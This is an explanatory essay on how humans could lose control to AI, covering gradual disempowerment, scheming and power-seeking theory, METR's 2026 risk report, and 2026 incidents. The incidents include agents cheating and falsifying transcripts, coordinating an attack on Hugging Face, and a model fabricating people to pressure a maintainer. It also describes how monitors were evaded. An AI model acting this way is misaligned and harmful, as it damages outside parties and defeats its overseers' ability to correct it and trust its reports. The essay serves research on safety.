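His point about differences between countries is harder to dismiss. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese state has tighter control over how companies deploy AI, so there is little reason to expect control to be handed over in the same way everywhere. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that countries which give up the economic benefits of AI may fall behind, which could leave people with the least influence in the most powerful economies. How far those countries would fall behind depends on the cost of keeping people involved, which neither side estimates.

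Jedlička accepts that some paths may lead to gradual disempowerment, that early choices can become very hard to undo, and that a long quiet decline could precede a sudden revolt. He mainly disputes that the process would be smooth.

### Would AI systems warn people, and could people reverse course?

One might expect an AI system that really served its users to tell them that they were losing power and help them keep it. Carl Shulman suggests something similar in his comment on Christiano's post, where he says that people with fairly well-aligned AI will use it to repair the damage. Kulveit and colleagues partly agree, since they suggest developing AI delegates that could represent people's interests and keep up with the speed of the systems around them.

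A company's AI could correctly warn its directors that if every firm automates, their customers will have no wages to spend. But directors who held back alone would still lose business to the firms that went ahead. They would need an agreement that binds their competitors, and AI might help them negotiate and enforce one. Much therefore depends on whether AI makes cooperation easier more quickly than it increases the reward for not cooperating. Nobody has yet been able to observe this across a whole society.

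Voters might simply elect a government that takes the work back or taxes the profits. The tax argument alone doesn't rule this out, because people who lose their wages still have their votes. Kulveit and colleagues therefore need the rest of their account, in which elections might continue while politicians rely on AI for advice and for the wording of laws, and AI shapes much of what voters know. This is a plausible account of how votes could lose their influence, but it describes a possible future, and voters can still remove governments today.

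Owners can also object, since shareholders can dismiss a manager or switch off a system. Kulveit and colleagues draw on Beren Millidge's comparison with the English landed aristocracy, who started the industrial revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Owning the old sources of wealth may therefore not be enough to keep power in a period of rapid growth. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, not to their own machines. Even if today's owners kept control, people with little property would have to rely on them.

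### What conversations with Claude show

The most direct measurement so far concerns individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors were at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They looked for conversations that could leave a user with false beliefs, that replaced the user's moral judgement with the AI's, or in which the user handed over personal decisions and actions. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 in the sample. The other two problems were each rated severe in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations.

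These figures describe the risk of harm, and signs that harm had occurred were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, such as a conspiracy theory, and in 0.018% they had taken an action that conflicted with their own values. Some had sent a partner a message that Claude wrote and immediately regretted it. The researchers found no confirmed cases involving moral judgements.

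About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of use.

Sharma and colleagues think they probably undercounted actual harm, because they saw each conversation in isolation and would have missed anyone who regretted a decision later. The severity ratings are also approximate. Over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, one level can be the difference between "moderate" and "severe". The results come from one company's users in a single week.

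Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, the share with moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. This could mean that people were relying on Claude more heavily, or that different people had started to leave ratings.

Users rated these risky conversations more favourably than average. That weakens the hope that AI systems will warn people, at least if developers train on such ratings. But Sharma and colleagues also tested a model of the kind that scores answers during training. On their 360 artificial prompts, choosing the answers it scored highest barely changed the rate of disempowering replies, which suggests that this kind of training does little to correct the problem but doesn't obviously make it worse.

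The study doesn't test the chain from wages to political power. It counts a lost skill as disempowerment only if the person needed it to understand the world or act on their values, so replacing navigation by the stars with GPS doesn't count. By this standard, a programmer who hands all of their work to Claude might not appear in the figures.

### If people choose to hand over control

Sharma and colleagues don't treat deference as harmful in itself, since people often have good reasons to follow someone else's judgement. In November 2026, AI leaders argued in public about whether a whole society should defer in this way.

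In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. By her account, they reason that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, keeping control becomes irrational or even unethical, much as it would make little sense to keep driving if automated cars were clearly safer. She cited Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in February that "life-critical, safety-critical cases" were ones to turn over to AI. He had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic told her that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

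Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

In response to the Axios report, Amodei wrote that it was absurd to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. According to Castro, he argued that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He distinguished AI that governs people from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

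Observers disagreed about how much Amodei's reply settled. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he hadn't addressed his earlier remarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the denial consistent with his public record. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought Amodei's writing and other Anthropic leaders' statements were evidence against it.

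Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is clear enough for a car but much less clear for a government, where drafting a law, assessing a tax return and planning a budget are all tasks. A state could automate all of them without ever deciding to let AI govern. All three executives could therefore sincerely oppose handing control to AI and still sell the products that bring about the handover Kulveit and colleagues describe.

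A willing handover counts as a loss of control only if people can't take the power back. A patient who follows a doctor's advice can still find another doctor. Similarly, a society would still be in control if it could dismiss its AI administrators, however much it had delegated to them. If it couldn't dismiss them, it would have lost control, even if everyone had agreed to the handover and the results were good. Their agreement would matter a great deal to whether the handover was justified, but people change their minds, and people born later would not have been asked.

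It is also doubtful how willingly people would hand over control. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an AI developer who expects a benevolent AI to rule humanity. He told Teslo this was "not my preferred outcome" but saw no other option once superintelligence exists. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said in a lecture that people in AI largely accept a handover because they think it is inevitable (*OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, The Harvard Crimson, 2026). Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, but describes the idea as extremely unpopular with the public.

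Mowshowitz argues that every real alternative is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI at all. The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes keeping people in control through monitoring and help from aligned AI, but Mowshowitz points out that this would require a limit on the pace of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set. If Mowshowitz is right, people would have to give or refuse their consent before anyone builds a superintelligent AI.

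## How an AI agent could break free of its operators

In the escape account, an AI agent can take control from its operators only after several steps. Suppose a company asks an agent to make a program run faster and scores the result with an automatic test. The agent first needs an aim that its operators did not intend, such as getting a high score by any means. It then has to recognise that they would stop it, find an opportunity to get round them and act without anyone noticing. Finally, it has to gain enough resources to keep running by itself and survive attempts to shut it down.

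The escape fails if any of these six steps fails. If each step succeeded half the time, independently of the others, all six would succeed only about 1.6% of the time. But the steps aren't independent, because a more capable agent would be better at several of them. Agents also get many chances to escape. At 50 million transcripts a week, the low end of Pistillo and colleagues' estimate for Anthropic, a one-in-ten-million chance of escape per transcript would mean an average of five escapes a week.

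### Where unintended aims come from

The word "aim" has a modest meaning here. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) defines a model as planning towards a goal if it consistently chooses actions by predicting whether they will lead to certain outcomes.

Training could give a model aims of this kind that nobody chose. Developers often reward a model for behaviour that people rate highly, but ratings only approximate what the developers want. In one experiment, researchers used human feedback to train a system to grab a ball with a claw. It learned instead to place the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grabbing. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. If training rewards reward hacking often enough, a model could learn a general aim of looking successful.

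An agent can also learn the wrong aim from accurate rewards. In another experiment, an agent earned rewards for opening boxes, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce during training, so it always made sense to collect them. When the researchers tested the agent with more keys than boxes, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that such simple systems tell us much about language models, which have learned a lot about human morality. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model can understand what people want without acting on it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, had already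 argued that the hard part is getting a system to pursue the right objectives for their own sake.

Better feedback would weaken this first link. So would other aims, such as honesty, if they were strong enough to override the unwanted one. But Ngo and colleagues warn that a capable agent might find loopholes. For example, one that valued both honesty and money could find profitable schemes that fit its own idea of honesty but not its developers'.

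### Why many aims favour resources and avoiding shutdown

An unintended aim doesn't have to lead to an escape. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electricity grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. This could do a lot of harm, but the system isn't trying to get more computing power or to stop engineers from correcting it.

The argument that an AI agent might try to break free of its operators is called instrumental convergence. Power helps with almost any objective, so agents with very different objectives have a reason to seek it. Carlsmith, drawing on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, lists several things that would help an agent achieve most objectives: staying in existence, keeping its objective unchanged, becoming more capable, developing technology and acquiring resources. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives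 the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee. It can't do so if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown, at least until it delivers the coffee.

If shutdown leads to one outcome and staying on leaves four others open, an agent with random preferences would favour one of those four 80% of the time. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved much more general results of this kind in 2021. They defined a state's power as its average value across many possible reward functions, and showed that the best strategies for random reward functions tend to lead to high-power states. But developers don't pick reward functions at random, so these theorems can't give the probability that a particular trained model will seek power.

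Simple systems sometimes discover that resources are useful. OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide and seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, yet both teams learned to take control of the objects. The experiment didn't penalise this, so the agents had little reason to avoid it.

Carlsmith combined this argument with others about incentives and the difficulty of alignment. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, an estimate he called highly unstable. A year later he raised it to more than 10%.

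Thorstad's main objection is that something can be useful to agents without overriding everything else they care about. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Most people who want more money also don't want to rule the world. Predicting a catastrophe would require showing that agents are likely to seek so much power that humanity permanently loses its own. Thorstad finds that neither the informal arguments nor Turner's theorems show this.

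Carlsmith had given part of an answer by arguing that people's restraint depends partly on how hard power is to get. Most people never try to build a billion-dollar company but would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. An AI agent might find power much easier to get than people do. That leaves Thorstad's point about scruples, and the question of how strong they would have to be.

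### When an escape would be worth attempting

In a later essay, Carlsmith concedes that he had left instrumental convergence too vague. An agent may have some reason to seek power and better reasons not to, so he compares its best "rogue" option with its best option within the rules. His example is an employee who could steal $10 million from her company. She would have a 50% chance of getting away with it, but she would have to lie and then live under a false name.

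A simplified version of the comparison says that the theft is worth attempting if

*p* × *A* − (1 − *p*) × *F* − *I* > *S*.

Here *p* is the chance of success, *A* is how much she values the prize (given the life she would lead afterwards), *F* is how much she dreads failure, *I* is how much she dislikes what she would have to do to get it, and *S* is how satisfied she is with her present job. Suppose that *A* is 100, *F* is 60, *I* is 10 and *S* is 20. With a 50% chance of success, the theft is worth 50 − 30 − 10 = 10, which is less than 20, so she keeps her job. She would choose the theft if the chance of success were above about 56%.

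If her scruples were stronger, with *I* at 70, a theft with a 90% chance of success would be worth only 14, so she would still keep her job. If success were certain, the theft would be worth 30 and she would steal the money. Her scruples would stop her even then only if *I* were at least 80. Thorstad could reply that most people's scruples about seizing power over humanity are at least that strong, and that a well-trained model's might be too.

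The disagreement is therefore partly about how powerful the agent is. An agent that could easily take over the world wouldn't need to worry about failure. It would also have many routes to choose from, and might find one its scruples allow. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a compatible conclusion through formal analysis. He finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but thinks the claim may predict little unless one knows the agent's final goals. He finds it more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

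For less powerful agents, operators can change several factors at once. Better monitoring lowers the chance that an attempt to break free succeeds, training can strengthen the agent's scruples, and an agent that can get most of what it wants within the rules has less to gain by breaking them. None of these measures has to be perfect, because operators can combine them, much as a business relies on both its employees' honesty and a locked safe.

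An agent might also never consider escaping. Carlsmith suggests that training could steer it away from plans that involve seizing power, much as most people don't routinely consider murder. But he doubts this would be easy to arrange for an agent that understands the world well and plans in pursuit of a flawed objective, because the agent would have to keep overlooking a useful option that it was able to see.

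### Hiding an aim until it is safe to act

If an agent recognised that its operators would stop it, it might do better to wait, as the influence-seeking systems do in the sudden failure Christiano describes. Ngo and colleagues add that performing well in training could help the agent keep its current aim, because training reinforces whatever produced a high score.

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls a model a schemer if it does well in training so that it, or other AI systems, can gain power later. He put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a somewhat better-than-human model that pursues goals, understands its own situation and has been through standard training on long, realistic tasks. His main reason is that a very wide range of long-term aims would produce the same good behaviour. Whether a model's aim was to make money or prove theorems, it could benefit from looking trustworthy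 first, so its developers could learn very little about that aim from good behaviour in tests.

He also gives reasons for comfort. A schemer has to spend effort working out how its behaviour now will serve its aims later, which could hurt its performance. Training might go on changing those aims anyway, in which case it would gain little by cooperating to protect them. And before a model understands that it is in training, it has no reason to hide an unwanted aim, so training can still penalise the aim whenever it lowers reward. Developers can add to these pressures by setting tighter time limits, making models reason in writing that people can read, and setting traps that are hard to tell from real chances to escape.

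Developers have to be careful how they respond to misbehaviour they catch, because penalising every case may teach a model which kinds go unnoticed instead of teaching it to behave better. The two outcomes can look the same from the outside.

### Could an agent escape without a lasting aim?

The argument so far assumes, perhaps wrongly, that trained models have lasting aims. A language model could cheat on one task and behave well on the next, with no aim that persists between them. Carlsmith's later essay explains that to seek power, an agent has to care about outcomes for long enough to acquire it and then use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from extra computing power but may not have time to get it. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial case for AI that plans over unlimited periods, though he expects companies to want agents that can, for instance, help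 a business grow over five years.

Researchers at Redwood Research, an organisation that works on controlling misaligned AI, argue that persistently pursuing a task score could be enough to lead an AI agent to break free of its operators. *Fitness-Seekers*, which they published in January 2026, describes AI systems that aim to do well by whatever measure determines their success in training. Such a system might pursue only a high score on its current task and have no plans for the world.

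A small example already shows how this could lead an agent to take resources. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had instructions to consult an older model, GPT-3.5, through an account that turned out to have no credit left. Claude noted that the scorer checked only the output, not how it was produced, then searched online for a free AI model and used that instead. This did little harm, but the agent knowingly went outside its instructions to get computing resources, only to finish a task.

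The danger depends on how much work counts towards one score. An agent that gets its score after an hour is very unlikely to overthrow its operators in that time. If it treats months of work as a single task, it has much longer to acquire and use resources, and seizing control of the scoring could become the best way to score well. Longer tasks also leave people with fewer checkpoints.

Redwood's researchers consider score-seekers safer than schemers in several ways. Developers can easily provide the rewards they seek. Score-seekers also tend not to protect one another, so a copy of a model that monitors another copy could report it in return for a reward. And they are usually noticeable at first, because they pursue immediate rewards instead of waiting for years. But if developers train a model until the warning signs disappear, they may end up with one that hides them better.

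Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes several ways score-seeking agents could cause serious harm. One agent might adopt a long-term aim while working on an ambitious task and pass it to others through shared notes or memory. A hostile person or another AI system could bribe score-seekers because they are easy to satisfy. Far more capable agents might take over just to make sure of their scores. The post calls the spread of a new aim between agents the most plausible direct route to catastrophe from internal deployment at present, but rates all such routes as implausible for now.

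This answers the objection well for small escapes, since an agent can break rules and take resources without any lasting aim. It is less convincing for large ones, because the catastrophes in Redwood's account mostly require agents to develop a longer-term aim, serve someone else's, or become vastly more capable.

### METR's test of four AI companies

For a long time, researchers had little evidence beyond theory. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) rated the theoretical case for power-seeking as relatively strong but found no convincing real-world examples. In early 2026, METR looked for evidence inside the companies that build the most capable agents.

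METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assesses whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that the models write as they work. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR sorted what it learned into means (what agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards).

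The agents' abilities were very uneven. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that they completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. According to 80,000 Hours, METR's researcher inside Anthropic compiled 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for evading the company's monitoring, and its best internal models could barely tell which were effective. Agents could also be bad at gaining resources legitimately. In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in any of its four attempts.

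METR's evidence on motive came largely from cheating. Agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in about 80% of attempts at a sufficiently hard version of one programming task. One agent that had to speed up a program tampered with the timer. Another, which had to rebuild a program from scratch, secretly ran the original and passed off the output as its own. A third got hold of the answer key and made its answer worse, reasoning that a perfect score might look suspicious.

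Companies report cheating rates far below the 80% figure in ordinary use, since agents mostly cheat when a task is very difficult or impossible. Newer models weren't necessarily more honest. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task 29% of the time, compared with 7% for the model before it.

Cheating shows that agents pursue scores in ways their operators don't want, and sometimes that they hide it, but not that they want to escape. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. A good schemer would leave no evidence of such action, but these agents were generally poor at hiding things, so the lack of cases is stronger evidence against scheming than it would be if they were stealthy. The evidence from early 2026 therefore fits Redwood's score-seekers better than Carlsmith's schemers.

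On opportunity, METR found that real monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. Agents often had much the same permissions as the employees they worked for, and monitoring didn't cover everything they could do. The researcher inside Anthropic spent three weeks acting as a misaligned model and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort.

A model would have found this much harder, because it has to do its difficult thinking in writing. METR concluded that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been able to read his notes. He estimated that a misaligned model taking enough actions to achieve anything meaningful would be found out within days, or weeks at most. Much of this protection depends on models continuing to reason in text that others can read, and would be lost if a model could plan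 an escape without writing anything down.

METR concluded that agents at the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. To survive, an agent would need to keep its access, run backups and leave a consistent trail across many separate records, and a single mistake could expose it. Anthropic and OpenAI also require two people to approve access to the files that make up a model, so an agent would struggle to copy itself elsewhere.

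These findings cover models from February and March 2026. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and planned a similar assessment for late 2026. By then there was more to examine, including that summer's incidents. METR's president described one of them to the US Senate in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026).

### What METR's assessment leaves out

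METR acknowledges several limits of its pilot. Any company could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its information. Companies could redact or anonymise what they had shared, and METR mentioned this only if it thought the omission was highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither firmly supported nor central, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. But the companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR stands by its conclusions. If these arrangements biased the report, they probably made it slightly too reassuring.

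The report's scope matters more for comparing the two accounts of loss of control. In a thread reproduced in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR says the report focuses on "AI agents intentionally causing harm within an AI company". That leaves out indirect ways of undermining human control, in which no agent intends harm, and agents that work for banks, governments or anyone else outside the AI industry.

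One such indirect danger is what Redwood's researchers call "Potemkin work", after the sham villages of Russian legend. Score-seeking agents do well on whatever people can check and neglect the rest. This is a particular problem in AI safety research, where good work is hard to recognise. A company could collect impressive safety studies and become more confident in its models without making them safer. The agents that wrote the studies would still be running where their operators put them, so METR would have no rogue deployment to find.

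## What happened when agents broke out of their limits in 2026

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not asked them to do this and had tried to keep them off the internet. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of agents carrying out an unauthorised attack together. A few months earlier, METR had judged it plausible that agents at AI companies could start small operations without humans knowing.

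Two accounts of the incident appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with a longer technical report, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist. OpenAI's account has more detail on how the incident began and ended, while the independent one has more on what the agents wrote to themselves and to each other.

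### How a test turned into an attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can break into software. Each agent gets a program with a particular weakness and has to use it to retrieve secret data, called a flag. Some tasks are broken because the weakness can't be used to reach the flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident.

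The agents talked to each other on a message board they had set up themselves. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, but the sandboxes shared a service for installing software. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on this service asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by late May some had also got onto the internet.

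OpenAI had several chances to notice what the agents were doing. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw some of this activity in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run where agents were using the shared service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. A week later, the agents' traffic crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, accidentally wiping the board, and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders in charge of the response still didn't know about the board or understand its significance.

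By the next day, agents had built a new one. The agent that started it was stuck on an impossible task and asked for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. One agent with an unusually large computing budget handed out hundreds of assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced to it.

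On 10 July an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face left exposed on the internet, and the next day agents got into the company's servers. More than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly joined in. They eventually ran their own commands on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The 90% figure doesn't describe a typical agent. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Even if the total was just 20,000, only about 6% used the board and 3.5% took part in the attack. Most agents that found the board were stuck on impossible tasks and already looking for ways to cheat.

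### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without completing the tasks. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automated scorer would also examine the record of their work to see whether they had used the intended weakness. The agents spent days trying to fool a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't have, and the attack did not improve their scores.

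They went into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about this scorer. Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and 66 in credentials or infrastructure that the group could use. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) had said that the models were looking for test solutions.

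Both aims are forms of reward hacking, but fooling a scorer is more worrying than stealing answers. An agent that wants answers can stop once it has them, but one that wants to fool whoever checks its work has a reason to tamper with the records of what it did. These agents falsified entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The falsified entries were small, obvious tests, though Wijk and colleagues can't rule out having missed subtler ones.

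OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with false entries in the transcripts it gave the investigators, unless its monitors use a different record.

The agents also helped one another. They shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempt so that others could learn from the result. Many of the agents that ran these experiments thought they had already forfeited their score, so they had less to lose. Redwood's researchers had suggested that score-seekers might report one another for a reward. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them did. Nobody had offered a reward for reporting, so Redwood's idea remains untested, but a company can't assume that agents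 will report each other unprompted.

### What the agents wrote about being out of bounds

In the 10 to 30 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues checked for this, agents often recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated because its instructions didn't cover Hugging Face. When a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the hesitant agent treated this as authorisation and carried on.

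A few agents refused. OpenAI quotes one that called the break-in "clearly unethical" and wrote "We won't." Although the group had broken into a company's servers, agents in it vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset and ask for access, because they considered this social engineering (manipulating people to get around security). The agents had some scruples, but these rarely changed what they did.

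### Which safeguards were off, and how the attack ended

OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran the test without several protections that its customers' models have: filters that block dangerous hacking, standing instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions. Monitors that read models' written reasoning covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not this test.

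OpenAI's later experiments suggest that these omissions mattered a lot. When the models ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI already knew about the breach when it improved its monitoring. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the staff who investigated the 27 June alert let the run continue.

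The attack died down before OpenAI knew about it. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably killed them but don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July.

Agents had meanwhile turned to OpenAI's own research systems, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to one of its computing clusters. An alert that day about unusual account activity led OpenAI to stop the tests, 11 days after the new message board appeared. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and connected the two incidents. It disclosed its involvement the next day.

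### The limits of a six-day investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and their findings changed a good deal between visits. By the end of the second visit, they had transcripts covering only about 30% of the relevant activity. The third visit brought this to more than 90%. They then discovered that agents had successfully falsified records, which an earlier search for deception had missed.

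The material was far too much for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, though it had taken part in the attack. They warn that it made mistakes, often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and could have misled them without their noticing. They also couldn't run the main model. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the findings about motives, which depend heavily on how one AI model interpreted others.

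The agreed scope left out the earlier events in training, the later break-in at OpenAI, the effectiveness of the safeguards, and whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

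### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic had reviewed. In each, the agent had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target. Each agent was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests, had left the connection open. Unlike OpenAI's agents, these agents therefore did not have to break through a barrier to reach the internet.

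The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared a name with its fictional target. In all four runs it recognised that the company was real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code on a public software registry, and 15 real systems installed it. Early on, it had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.
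- An internal research model broke into a company's application, but stopped when it worked out that the company had nothing to do with the exercise.

In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them to both. In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment and conceded that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed.

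Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and made it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed separate copies of the model individual pieces of evidence without the rest of the transcript, those copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic calls the model's behaviour in the full transcript biased reasoning, meaning that it interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

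The internal model's restraint was also less reassuring than it had looked, because the model kept attacking in most of the reruns. Opus 4.7, however, attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that it had no permission.

The September assessment also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic found no sign that agents in any of the four incidents had coordinated, pursued goals beyond the task or tried to evade oversight.

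### The UK AI Security Institute's test

On 28 July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a similar problem in its own testing. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

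In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Mythos 5 was trying to deceive people, whereas OpenAI's agents had mostly tried to deceive automated systems.

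AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters, so no agent had to escape from its sandbox. It also hadn't told them to leave the public alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the challenge had no legitimate solution. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed to solve it legitimately, so impossible tasks can't fully explain the behavior.

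Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August AISI was still unsure how far the agent had understood that its actions were real. AISI's analysis up to then had produced mixed evidence. AISI also cautioned that it had seen only a small number of events under very specific conditions, so it couldn't say how likely such behaviour was elsewhere.

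### Faulty tests or faulty dispositions?

One interpretation is that the tests were mostly to blame. OpenAI's technical report attributes the Hugging Face attack to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", including impossible tasks and very persistent models. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been sealed as intended. It also thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

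But different models behaved differently in the same test, which suggests that the tests weren't the main cause. In AISI's challenge, Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. These runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left public notes and accounts that later agents used. Some of the other models may also have been less capable rather than more scrupulous.

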